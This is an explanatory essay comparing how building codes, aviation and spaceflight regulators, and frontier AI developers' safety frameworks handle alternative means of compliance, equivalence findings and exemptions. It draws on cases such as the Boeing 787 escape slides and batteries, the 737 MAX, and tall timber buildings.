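# Alternative means of compliance and exceptions in frontier AI safety frameworks

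## What is an alternative means of compliance, and how does it differ from an exemption?

An alternative means of compliance is a method, other than the one a safety rule lists, that the responsible authority accepts as meeting the same requirement. An exemption is permission not to meet the requirement. The two are easy to confuse because a firm applying for either is asking not to do what the text prescribes, and because the legal labels overlap. But the firm has to prove different things in each case, and the public can end up with different amounts of protection. Building officials, aviation authorities and nuclear regulators have long dealt with such requests. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems now face a similar problem, because they have begun to publish safety rules for themselves while the technology keeps changing.

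Suppose a building code requires sprinklers in every large storage room, and the owner of an archive does not want water near the paper. The owner might install a system that smothers fires with gas and ask the building official to accept that it does the same job as sprinklers. Or the owner might leave the room without any extinguishing system, concede that this breaks the rule, and argue that thicker fire walls and a night guard make up for it. The owner might instead ask for permission to leave out the sprinklers because the pipes would ruin a historic ceiling. Finally, the owner might argue that an archive is not a "storage room" under the code, or lobby to change the code.

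| What the owner does | Usual name | What the owner must show | What happens to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the requirement by another method | Alternative means of compliance | The method does the same job at least as well | Stays level, if the showing is sound |
| Misses the requirement and makes up for it | Equivalent level of safety | Other features offset the whole shortfall | Stays level overall, though the risk may shift |
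| Seeks permission not to comply | Exemption | Whatever grounds the law lists, such as hardship | May fall, unless the law also requires equal safety |
| Argues for another reading of the rule | Interpretation | The words will bear that reading | Nobody has to check |
| Campaigns for a new text | Amendment | The change is good policy for everyone the rule covers | Rises or falls for everyone |

An alternative can look very like an equivalence finding. Which one applies depends on how broadly the official states the requirement. The gas system meets a requirement for "a system that puts out a fire", but if the requirement is "sprinklers", it falls short and has to make up for that. Either way, the official, who is the adjudicator here (the person or body that allows or refuses a departure), has to believe that the room will be as safe as the code would have made it.

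Under the International Building Code, a model code that many communities use as the basis of their law, the gas system would be treated as an alternative. According to WABO's *2024 IBC Update*, a briefing on the code's newest edition, a substitute must at least equal what the code prescribes in quality, strength, effectiveness, durability and safety, including fire safety. Cost is not one of the criteria. An official who refuses a substitute must give the reasons in writing.

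The word "exemption" does not indicate whether safety is maintained, because the grounds for granting one vary widely. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021), a study of how American authorities lift obligations, gives several examples. Under a federal statute on commercial vehicles, the Secretary of Transportation may exempt a person from a regulation if the Secretary finds that safety would likely be at least as great as under the rule. A small refinery, by contrast, can get out of a renewable-fuel requirement by showing "disproportionate economic hardship". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) may waive any of its rules for "good cause". A "variance" is case-by-case relief from a code or standard, and what the applicant must show depends on the statute behind it. An official can also excuse a firm without any paperwork by declining to enforce a rule, but the firm then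 has no written assurance that this will last.

An owner who wins an argument about what a rule means has not shown anything about fire safety, but the definition of a single term can greatly change what a rule covers. Coglianese and colleagues describe a federal rule that forbids hospital staff to flush unused medicines down the drain, but only medicines that count as "hazardous waste". Most do not, so most still go down the drain. An amendment also differs in how many cases it covers. They distinguish "dispensations", which an agency grants case by case once a rule exists, from "carveouts", which lawmakers write into the rule for a whole category. The archive owner's exemption is a dispensation, so every other storage room remains under the old duty. A new clause for archives would be a carveout, which every archive could use without asking.

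### Why rules need an outlet

The sprinkler rule is prescriptive because it specifies the measure to be used. A performance-based rule specifies only the result, such as containing a fire in the room for two hours, and lets the owner choose the method. Under a purely performance-based rule, nobody needs to apply for an alternative, because any method that achieves the result complies.

Few rules purely set a result or purely prescribe a method, as a review published by the UK government also found. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) reports on a workshop of regulators and researchers who preferred to speak of a spectrum. For example, a regulator can require that trackside vegetation not become a fire hazard, or that it stay at least three feet from the rails. Both rules name a result, but the second leaves the railway little choice about how to comply. Similarly, an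 American court said in 1988, in a passage quoted by the Mercatus Center, that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from a rule requiring vehicles to have lights.

Many regulators prescribe a measure but add what Coglianese and Nash call an equivalency clause, which lets a firm opt out of the measure if it can demonstrate comparable performance by other means. This gives small firms something definite to follow, which some firms prefer to working out their own solution, while inventive firms can use a different method.

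The demonstration is the hard part. An inspector can measure what comes out of a smokestack, but the owner of an archive has to predict how it will behave in a fire, often with a computer model. One workshop participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion" when firms interpret such models in their own favour. Participants also noted that the level of safety a prescriptive rule delivers is sometimes unknown, so there may be no measured benchmark for showing that an alternative is "as safe as the rule". In 2003, Coglianese and Nash could not find any systematic study comparing the effects of performance-based rules with those of other kinds.

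Better drafting can't fully solve the problems of prescriptive rules, because a rule is a generalisation and rule-writers have to guess at the cases. The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* gives Coglianese's view that prescription suits a risk that is shared across firms and relatively stable. Where firms differ or the risk changes, the same rule will be too strict for some and too lax for others. A sprinkler requirement may be too strict for an archive, for example. As an example of rules that were too lax, Coglianese and colleagues mention old American dust rules for mines, which required air sampling over eight hours even where miners worked longer shifts.

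Applications for relief correct only rules that are too strict, because a firm has no reason to report a rule it finds too lax.

The classic defence of waivers is the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Wait Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (1969). A Chicago radio station had to go silent at night because the FCC reserved its frequency after dark for stations serving remote areas with no local radio. The station proposed an antenna that would direct its signal away from those areas, and argued that it could then break the rule without defeating its purpose. The FCC turned the application away, partly because the station would be violating the rules and had not challenged the policy behind them. The court found this reasoning startling, because a waiver presupposes that the rule is valid and that the applicant would otherwise violate it, so neither fact can be a reason to refuse. It sent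 the case back to the FCC for a fuller answer, without deciding that the station should get the waiver.

They argued more broadly that a "limited safety valve" lets an agency apply the rule more strictly everywhere else, while a rule applied without regard to hardship or its own purpose is more likely to be undercut. But an agency must not tolerate the "evisceration of a rule by waivers", and it should grant waivers under a stated standard and at least publish its reasons. Judge Danaher dissented because he thought the FCC had looked hard enough at the request. On the station's own figures, the new signal would have interfered with reception across some 70,700 square miles, home to about 2.2 million people.

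The safety-valve argument works only while exceptions stay rare. American medical device regulation is the standard cautionary example. A device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already approved can skip the full review, and by 2011 only about 1% of devices reached the market through full review. David Kessler, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, described the equivalence route as a little loophole that became the rule. Coglianese and colleagues add that 70% of recalls of high-risk devices between 2005 and 2009 involved products that had taken this route. That is weaker evidence against the route than it seems, since a route that most devices take will produce most of the recalls even if its devices are no worse. More importantly, the exception is itself an equivalence test, which shows that requiring equivalence does not keep an exception narrow if the adjudicator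 applies the requirement loosely.

Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, federal officials routinely exempted deepwater offshore drilling operators from certain requirements, mostly for testing blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency. They approved further exemptions days before the accident. Coglianese and colleagues conclude only that the exemptions appear to have contributed to the accident.

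They also give a reason to expect this sort of drift. The firm that wants relief is organised and knows what it stands to gain, while the people who would bear the extra risk are scattered and may never hear of the request. They say American law also places fewer procedural checks on lifting an obligation than on imposing one. In federal legal texts, they counted one obligation-lifting word for every five or six obligation-imposing ones. This shows how common the power is, but not how often agencies use it, because agencies seldom publish individual grants in those texts.

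### Safety frameworks for AI

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on when its models become dangerous and what it will do then. The first ones appeared in 2023. By December 2025, twelve developers had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR. The frameworks focus on models that could cause a catastrophe by helping people make biological or chemical weapons, helping them mount serious cyberattacks, or taking over AI research.

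Most frontier AI safety frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. In the archive example, the size of the room is the threshold and the sprinkler is the safeguard. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical education who want to make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The safeguards for it include classifiers (separate AI models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers), extra vetting for users who need the filters relaxed, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this an "if-then" structure. It also describes a further judgement, once the safeguards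 are in place, on whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with the safeguards the company plans for itself and the more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. The version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* that METR compared requires safeguards before release if a model reaches a "High" threshold, and during development if it reaches a "Critical" one.

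Outsiders learn how a developer has applied its framework mainly from what the developer publishes. A system card, released with a new model, describes the model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic also issues Risk Reports, which describe its models' abilities, the threats they might pose and the measures in place against those threats. The reports give the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic removes some sensitive details before publication and aims to have credible outsiders review the reports.

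Unlike the archive owner, who did not write the fire code, an AI developer writes its own framework, which undermines the analogy. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) points out that no universal standard exists for an acceptable level of risk, so each developer sets its own. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for their own revision. California now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but developers still define the thresholds in it.

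Changing the code is the slowest of the five options for the archive owner, but it may be the quickest for a developer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. After later revisions, Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating its own plans from its advice to the industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post giving personal views on the change, points out that the company had always had the power to do this, although some readers had thought the policy was more binding.

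How often rules are revised is a sign of how quickly their subject changes. ICC, which publishes the building codes, updates them every three years to cover new materials and methods. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In the latest, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which safeguards will be needed, and warns that the details of its current ones may change.

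Part of the reason is that people try to defeat AI safeguards. As the Frontier Model Forum observes, aviation risk management mostly deals with unintentional failure, whereas AI frameworks deal much more with deliberate misuse. People who want a model's help with a weapon study its filters and share what works. Anthropic (2026) set out its planned safeguards in October 2024, in a log of the policy's history that it still maintains. It expected to update its classifiers regularly and retrain them rapidly against newly discovered attacks. Where a trusted partner needed the standard safeguards adjusted, careful vetting of that partner would serve as a "compensating control", a term from older fields for a measure that offsets the absence of a required one.

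A framework that names a particular filter tends to become outdated as the developer changes its filter. A framework that specifies only the result avoids this problem, but someone has to judge whether each new safeguard achieves that result. A developer with a better safeguard than the one its framework names can amend the framework first, or it can deploy the replacement and argue that it does the same job.

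## How does aviation approve a departure from a safety rule?

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, the government's approval of the design, before it can sell an aircraft. If the manufacturer wants to use its own safeguard instead of the prescribed one, the regulator has to settle that departure in writing before it issues the certificate. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has four main routes for approving a departure. The applicant has to prove something different under each.

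| Route | When it applies | Test | Public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent level of safety finding | The design misses an airworthiness rule | Other factors make up for the shortfall | None |
| Special condition | The rules have no adequate standard for a novel feature | The added standard gives safety equivalent to the existing rules | Usually before the decision |
| Alternative method of compliance | An owner wants to correct a known unsafe condition in another way | The proposal gives an "acceptable" level of safety | None |
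| Exemption | An applicant wants relief from a rule | Public interest, plus a showing on safety | Usually 20 days |

Equivalence findings rest on a single clause in the federal regulation *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (eCFR, as of June 2026). It allows a design to miss an airworthiness provision if other factors compensate for it and "provide an equivalent level of safety". The clause does not cover the noise, emissions and fuel-efficiency rules, so a manufacturer cannot use extra safety to make up for excess noise. The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe, so it can reject a design that meets every specific rule.

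Special conditions add to the rules, and the FAA can impose them without being asked. If a novel or unusual feature makes the existing standards inadequate, the agency writes new ones for that design. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), an internal order, bars staff from using special conditions to tighten the standards for ordinary features. Staff must go ahead with a special condition even when the manufacturer already complies voluntarily, so that the certificate records exactly which standards the aircraft had to meet.

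The FAA normally publishes a proposed special condition for comment, although the law does not require this. Under eCFR's *General Rulemaking Procedures*, the agency may take comments after its decision if waiting for them would significantly delay delivery of the aircraft, which the regulation treats as contrary to the public interest. A manufacturer's timetable can therefore affect when outsiders can comment.

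When the FAA discovers an unsafe condition in aircraft already in service, it issues an airworthiness directive, which orders owners to correct the problem in a particular way. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directive (AD)* explains that there may be other solutions. Anyone may propose one, called an alternative method of compliance, or ask for a different deadline. eCFR's *May I address the unsafe condition* requires the alternative to provide "an acceptable level of safety", but not to match the directive's solution. The owner may use the alternative only if the responsible FAA manager approves it.

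An exemption is the most public of the four. The petitioner must explain how it would benefit the public as a whole, and either why it would not reduce safety or how it would keep safety at least equal to what the rule provides. The federal statute requires only that the FAA find the exemption to be in the public interest, and the agency's own procedures add the safety requirement. An applicant can't rely on hardship alone, unlike a small refinery seeking an exemption under the renewable-fuel rules.

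Under its procedures, the FAA publishes a notice of the petition in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and puts its decision in a public docket. It can skip the notice for good cause, for example if it has granted identical relief before. If the FAA denies the petition, the petitioner has 60 days to ask it to reconsider, and must point to a significant new fact, an important factual error or a misreading of law or precedent.

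### An equivalence finding, step by step

The escape slides on Boeing's 787 show how a finding works. The rule required a slide to be fully erect within six seconds after it began to deploy, though an earlier version had allowed ten. According to the FAA's *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding for Escape Slide Inflation Times* (2005), Boeing had certified its original 767s and 777s under the older limit. When it developed later versions with the same slides, it thought they might not meet the six-second limit. The FAA accepted the slides anyway, for the 767-400ER in 1998 and for two new versions of the 777 in 2001. The 787's slides would be similar, and Boeing asked the FAA to treat them similarly.

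In return, Boeing had to show that the door and slide together would be ready within ten seconds of someone operating the door. Unlike the six-second limit, this included the time it took to open the door. The existing rules allowed a further ten seconds for that, so a design that barely complied could have taken about 16 seconds to give passengers a usable slide, if the slide started only once the door was open. The FAA pointed out that the rules already used a ten-second overall limit for another type of exit.

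The substitute was arguably stricter than the rule in the way that matters to someone trying to get out. It was also checkable, because the FAA required Boeing to demonstrate the ten seconds in repeated certification tests.

The FAA tracks such a request in an issue paper, a running record of an unresolved question in a certification project. The agency adopted issue papers because staff had been handling these questions in conversation and by letter, and many went unnoticed until late in a project. Under the 2014 order, which the FAA still lists as active, the process runs as follows:

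1. The manufacturer requests the finding and supplies the data. The FAA does not take a position until it has the request.
2. The FAA office running the project drafts the issue paper, with the manufacturer's proposal and the agency's response.
3. The two sides try to agree on a conclusion. If the FAA's own staff are deadlocked, managers decide.
4. The project office drafts a memo explaining the finding and recommends approval.
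5. A different FAA office, which is responsible for the standards for that class of aircraft, compares the issue paper with those from other projects. Its manager has to approve both documents before the agency can issue the certificate.

For the 787 slides, the FAA's Seattle office originated the finding, and the manager of the Transport Airplane Directorate signed it on 30 August 2005. This separation matters because the project staff work with the manufacturer for years and have a schedule to keep.

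The memo is public and must identify the rule, describe the compensating features and explain why they provide the safety that the rule intended. It also records what must be maintained for the finding to remain valid, and its reference number appears on the aircraft's certificate data sheet. The FAA may release a closed issue paper after removing commercially sensitive material to the manufacturer's satisfaction, but it treats an open one as exempt from disclosure. Outsiders can therefore check the reasoning only after the decision, and usually without the test data.

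Boeing had to apply again for the 787 despite two earlier findings on nearly identical slides, but those findings made the outcome easier to predict because the reviewing office looks for consistency. The FAA's *Q3 2025 Transport Airplane Issues List and Release Notes* (2025) lists where manufacturers may need an equivalence finding and which existing special conditions they can request by letter. The FAA's *List of Part 25 Rules with ARAC Recommendations* identifies rules for which an applicant may seek a finding or an exemption based on an advisory committee's proposals. The 2014 order treats a recurring issue paper as a sign that the agency should turn it into general guidance.

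A precedent can also become evidence. Another 787 finding concerned the lever that extends the wing flaps, which the rule places behind the throttles. Boeing put it to the right of them. The purpose of the rule is to keep pilots from grabbing the wrong control, and the FAA's *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding on the Wing Flap Control Lever* (2006) lists four compensating features:

- Seven earlier Boeing models had the same or a similar arrangement, with over 480 million flight hours and no reported problems with the levers' positions.
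- The levers were further apart from left to right than the rule required.
- A pilot had to lift the flap lever before moving it, unlike the throttles.
- The airspeed displays gave the crew additional information about the flaps.

These are not equally strong. The extra display might help a pilot notice a mistake but would not prevent one, and the FAA left it out when it explained why the design was equivalent. The service record is the strongest evidence, although some problems may have gone unreported. Boeing had 480 million hours of experience with an unusual lever because regulators had let it fly aircraft with that lever for decades. The FAA also counted pilots' familiarity with other Boeing cockpits in the design's favour. A new company with an equally good lever would have had neither advantage and would have needed other evidence.

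### Spaceflight rules with a fixed core

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches and re-entries. In March 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that one performance-based rule, Part 450, would now govern all of this licensing. eCFR's *Launch and Reentry License Requirements* obliges an applicant to meet each requirement unless the applicant "clearly and convincingly demonstrates" that an alternative provides an equivalent level of safety. The aircraft clause does not specify how strong the proof must be.

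An older edition of the FAA's spaceflight regulations defined "equivalent" as "approximately equal", which is less demanding than the word sounds. An applicant could show this with or without numbers. Under that definition, the applicant needs strong evidence of rough equality.

Some requirements allow no substitute. The most important are the limits on public risk in eCFR's *Safety Requirements*. The expected number of public casualties must not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁴ per launch, or an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty in any launch. The same limits apply separately to re-entry. An operator also cannot offer a substitute for the rules on preventing collisions with people and property in orbit, or on safely disposing of a spent rocket stage.

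The fixed core includes a requirement that an operator's risk analysis use accurate data and valid statistics, and that its results be at least as cautious as those from past mishaps, tests or other sound benchmarks. Otherwise, an operator could meet a fixed numerical limit by switching to a weaker method of calculating risk, without making the rocket any safer.

The bar applies only to claims of equivalence, so an operator can still ask for a waiver. Federal law allows one if it is in the public interest and does not jeopardise public safety, property, national security or foreign policy. But the FAA's *Updates to Rulemaking and Waiver Procedures* acknowledges that the law does not let the agency waive the requirement for a launch or re-entry licence or permit if a human being would be on board.

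Operators have found the equivalence procedure hard to use. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026), written by an advisory committee of industry and government members, calls it "entirely opaque". Committee members had seen the FAA make findings both on request and on its own initiative, and the agency rarely gave written reasons. The committee asked that the FAA be required to notify applicants of each decision and justify it. The text in force in June 2026 did not include this requirement.

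Launch companies have an interest in criticising the FAA because they want quicker licences. This request is hard to fault, though, since the FAA already publishes its reasons in aircraft cases. The committee also argued that an operator cannot tell which later changes would need a new approval unless it knows which part of its alternative persuaded the FAA.

### The European scheme

European Union regulations set binding aviation safety requirements, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes "acceptable means of compliance" for meeting them. An airline does not have to use the published means, but if it does, the authorities accept that it has met the requirements. EASA can update the means without new legislation.

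An airline that wants to use its own method to meet a safety rule can propose an "alternative means of compliance". Under the EU's 2012 air operations regulation, a certified airline must send its national authority a full description of the method and an assessment showing that it would still meet the binding rule. The airline cannot use the method until the authority approves it. The authority then notifies EASA and informs the other member states. Approval covers only the airline that applied, so other airlines must apply separately to use the same method.

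Unlike Boeing with its slides, the airline meets the rule, so it has nothing to compensate for. The authority compares the new method with the binding requirement, not the published method. This works well if the requirement is specific enough to test against. If the rule only requires a procedure to be "adequate", the published method may be the only concrete indication of how much safety is required, and the authority will probably compare the two methods anyway.

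Similarly, in the United States, the FAA's advisory circulars describe one way to comply, but not the only way. The FAA says the most common type of issue paper settles a particular method of compliance. Europe also allows departures for aircraft designs. The UK CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, has reproduced an EASA document on the Boeing 737 that lists selected special conditions, deviations and equivalent safety findings.

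### The 787 batteries and the 737 MAX 7

In October 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the 787's lithium-ion batteries because the existing rules did not adequately address their hazards. One condition required the design to prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure.

On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, a battery failure forced an All Nippon Airways 787 to make an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. The FAA grounded American 787s that day, and other authorities followed. Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, but the two failures happened before the worldwide fleet had flown 100,000 hours.

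The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in late 2014 that the Boston fire began with a short circuit inside one battery cell, which caused overheating that spread to neighbouring cells. It blamed Boeing for not designing against the most severe effects of such a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing this deficiency during certification.

The special condition had identified the right danger five years earlier, but the demonstration that the battery met the condition was flawed. Boeing had concluded from its tests that a failure in one cell would not spread to others, and the FAA accepted this. The 787s returned to service in the spring of 2013 with more insulation between the cells and a steel enclosure that vented smoke out of the aircraft, so the design no longer depended on every cell behaving as predicted.

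The 737 MAX 7 case concerned an exemption. In August 2023 the FAA issued an airworthiness directive for MAX aircraft already in service. If pilots left the engine anti-ice system on for too long in dry air, the inlet at the front of the engine could overheat and break apart, and debris might hit the fuselage or wings. The directive required pilots to limit use of the system in those conditions to five minutes.

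Boeing still needed certification for the MAX 7, a smaller version with the same problem. It asked for an exemption until the end of May 2026 while it designed a permanent fix. Boeing argued that the pilots' procedure would keep the risk acceptably low until then. It had a reasonable point about consistency, since larger MAX aircraft were already carrying passengers under that procedure. Critics replied that a pilot could easily forget to turn off a switch, and that regulators should not certify a new model with a known defect of this kind.

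On 5 January 2024, while the request was pending, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The blowout was unrelated to the anti-ice system but brought intense scrutiny of Boeing. Senator Tammy Duckworth publicly urged the FAA to refuse the exemption. Boeing promised an engineering solution before certification and withdrew the request on 29 January, so the FAA never ruled on it.

We therefore cannot infer from the withdrawal whether the request met the legal test. Because the docket was public, pilots, campaigners and a senator could read Boeing's argument and object to it before the agency decided, which they could not have done with an equivalence finding. It is less clear whether such public scrutiny improves decisions, because the decisive pressure came after an unrelated accident.

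### Approval by the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers to set up internal units that make many of the checks on its behalf. This programme is called Organization Designation Authorization. The manufacturer pays the unit's members, and an FAA team oversees the unit.

Delegation mostly covers checks that a design complies with the rules as written. The FAA keeps equivalence findings, special conditions and exemptions for itself, but it partly delegates the approval of alternative methods of compliance. Airworthiness directives mandate safety fixes, and those for Boeing aircraft commonly let company employees in Boeing's unit approve alternative repairs and modifications, provided the FAA has authorised the unit to make such findings.

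The arrangement came under scrutiny after two 737 MAX 8s crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. MCAS had entered service through ordinary certification, not through any of the four routes for departures.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that FAA staff had not known enough about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some members of its delegated unit. A US House committee reached harsher conclusions in September 2020. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated staff who responded had perceived undue pressure.

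Inquiries differed on whether delegation was the problem. A special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it. The disagreement is partly about what would replace delegation. If the FAA took all the work back, it would need many more specialists, and the people who know a new aircraft system best would often still work for the manufacturer.

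The House committee also described cases in which the FAA kept a decision for itself and its managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. One concerned the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. The committee also criticised the FAA for accepting that a newer rule on cockpit warnings would be impractical to apply to the MAX. A provision for modified versions of older aircraft allows this kind of exception, and it does not require the manufacturer to compensate for not meeting the newer rule.

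In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve individual members of the delegated units, restricted delegation of work on new safety-critical features, and prohibited managers from interfering with unit members. Boeing also reorganised its unit. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against unit members.

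## How do building officials judge a substitute for what the code prescribes?

The owner of a building usually applies to a local official, who may never have seen the proposed product before, whereas an aircraft manufacturer applies to a national regulator with specialist staff. The local official applies whatever version of the code the state or locality has adopted. In April 2026, Guam still used 2009 editions and American Samoa used a 1964 code from an older series, according to *International Codes-Adoption by State* (2026), a chart from the codes' publisher, the International Code Council.

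Older editions of the International Building Code put the rule on substitutes in section 104.11. BNP Media's *2024 International Building Code Updates* explains that the 2024 edition expanded the rule and moved it to section 104.2.3. The International Code Council's *2027 International Building Code* was due in mid-October 2026, but many officials will work under the earlier texts for years.

Under the 2024 text, which WABO reproduces, the official must approve a substitute that is satisfactory, complies with the intent of the code and is at least equivalent in six qualities, so far as each applies. For the archive's gas system, "effectiveness" would include whether the room is airtight enough to hold the gas, and what happens if the fire restarts once the cylinders are empty. "Durability" would cover whether the valves still work in twenty years. "Safety, other than fire safety" would cover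 the risk of suffocation, which some extinguishing gases pose. Strength would hardly matter. The intent test also covers firefighters, whom the owner may not have considered, because the International Code Council's *2021 International Building Code* lists their reasonable safety as one of its purposes.

The owner cannot make up for a shortfall in one respect by doing better in another, as an aircraft manufacturer can. A very effective gas system that soon corrodes would therefore not qualify. In practice the official has some latitude, because there is no agreed scale for "quality" or "effectiveness".

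The sixth quality used to be "fire resistance", which usually means how long a wall or floor can hold back a fire. A panel can do well on that measure even if flames spread quickly across its surface. The 2024 edition refers to "fire safety" instead. The International Code Council's *BCAC PC Report* (2022), from the committees behind the change, proposed that officials also consider how easily a material ignites, how fast flames spread over it, and how much heat and smoke it gives off.

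An official who is unsure about a substitute can require a report from an engineer or laboratory, at no cost to the jurisdiction. The official can also require tests, which must be done by a tester the official accepts. If no recognised test procedure exists, the official approves one. Tests supporting a substitute must be large enough to predict how the finished installation will perform, so burning a small sample may not be enough. A physical test is not always required, because an applicant can submit a report based on analysis if it sets out the criteria and the official accepts its author.

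Under the 2024 text, building officials must give written reasons for refusing a substitute but not for approving one. The application and the decision go into the official records, and the public can inspect approvals. Neighbours and future tenants can therefore find out that the official accepted a substitute, but perhaps not why. In the International Code Council's *2025 Group B Proposed Changes to the I-Codes* (2025), New York State officials proposed that the residential code require a written finding of equivalence before approval and rule out anything the code specifically prohibits. There is a good case for the written finding, because nobody involved in an approval has much reason to question it, whereas a disappointed applicant will scrutinise a refusal.

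### Modifications, variances and appeals

An owner who has no substitute to offer can ask for a modification, which is relief from a requirement because of practical difficulty. For example, the stairs in an old building might be two inches too narrow, and widening them would mean moving a structural wall. Under Snohomish County's *Modifications*, a typical local provision, the official must find that a special reason makes the strict letter of the code impractical. The modification must also respect the code's purpose and must not lessen "health, accessibility, life and fire safety, or structural requirements". Read literally, the last condition would rule out almost any modification, since most of a building code concerns one of those subjects, so officials presumably ask whether the building as a whole would be less safe.

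An official cannot avoid these conditions by calling the relief an interpretation, because under the 2024 code an interpretation may not have the effect of waiving a specific requirement.

Variances for flood-prone land allow more risk, at least to the owner. In the 2022 proposal, the International Code Council committees list the conditions for building below the normal flood elevation. The site must be unusual, and the lot must be impossible to develop without the variance. The variance must be the minimum necessary and must not raise flood heights or create additional threats to public safety. The owner must also receive a written warning that insurance will cost more and that building lower increases the risks to life and property. Only the applicant receives this warning, although later occupants will live with the same risk.

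A Washington State statute on access to buildings for disabled people goes further by letting a local authority waive an access standard for a particular building if the authority finds compliance impractical. The waiver clause does not require an equivalent substitute. The board of appeals can review the decision.

Elsewhere, appeal boards generally have less freedom. The Massachusetts Board of Building Regulations and Standards' *Code of Massachusetts Regulations* lets an owner argue that the official misread the code, that its provisions do not fully apply, or that the owner's construction is "equally good or better". The appeal board cannot waive a requirement. The City of Portland also lets its board consider modifications, and it adds accessibility to the qualities in which a substitute must be equivalent, but it too forbids waivers. These boards can therefore disagree with the official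 about whether the archive's gas system is as good as sprinklers, but they cannot excuse the owner from having an adequate system because sprinklers would be expensive.

### From special approval to code text

An approval under section 104.2.3 covers one building. A manufacturer with a new wall panel would have to persuade hundreds of officials separately, each studying the same test results. Product evaluation reports reduce this work. An agency that the official recognises assesses the panel against stated criteria, and the manufacturer can submit its report with every application. The official must still approve the panel for each installation. One of the main agencies in the United States is a subsidiary of the ICC, and manufacturers pay for its evaluations.

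The 2022 proposal called for agencies to develop their criteria with public input and let the public review them. The 2024 text requires the agency only to identify the criteria in its report and, where required, provide them to the official. The difference matters because an agency's criteria can influence far more buildings than any one official's decision.

If a method becomes common, its supporters may try to get it written into the code. Covered shopping malls, for example, were an "alternative design" until 1982, according to Thornburg's (2024) training slides for Montana officials. Anyone can propose a change to the code. Proposals go through public hearings and then a vote of ICC's government members, according to the American home builders' association (NAHB, *2027 Building Codes Finalized*, 2026).

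Tall timber buildings have recently gone through this process. Under the 2018 code, a timber building with sprinklers could be at most 85 feet tall, with up to six storeys for offices or five for flats. By then, manufacturers were making large structural panels by gluing layers of boards crosswise. Thick timber burns more slowly than people expect, because the charred surface insulates the wood beneath. But it also adds fuel to a fire, and early panels could shed their burning layers and expose fresh wood.

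| Date | Building or code | Height | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Brock Commons, Vancouver | 18 storeys, 174 feet | Regulation for this building alone |
| 2017 | Framework, Portland, Oregon | 12 storeys | Special approval |
| 2018 | Carbon12, Portland, Oregon | 8 storeys, 85 feet | Special approval |
| 2021 edition | International Building Code | Up to 18 storeys and 270 feet | General rule |
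| 2022 | Ascent, Milwaukee | 25 storeys, 284 feet | Special approval |

The designers of Brock Commons covered nearly all its timber with fire-resistant gypsum board, which made approval easier but hid the wood. Framework's designers supported their application with fire and earthquake tests and received a permit in June 2017. The developer shelved the project a year later because of its cost, so there is no record of how the building would have performed in use.

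The ICC had meanwhile set up a committee on tall wood buildings. In 2017 researchers ran five fire tests on a full-scale two-storey apartment structure in a federal laboratory, varying how much timber they left exposed. The ICC's members then approved changes for the 2021 edition that created three new categories of timber building. Buildings of up to 18 storeys and 270 feet must have all their timber covered. Those of up to 12 storeys and 180 feet may leave some exposed, and those of up to nine storeys and 85 feet may leave most of it exposed.

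When the members voted, the tallest modern timber building in the United States had eight storeys. They relied on tests, calculations and some foreign experience, without a long service record like that of Boeing's flap lever. Requiring such a record first would have been circular, because nobody could build tall timber in quantity without a general rule. Instead, the code required more protection for taller buildings.

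Developers still need special approval for buildings that exceed the new limits, as Ascent did with its 19 timber storeys on a concrete base. Its designers had to get that approval from Milwaukee and commissioned further fire tests on the columns.

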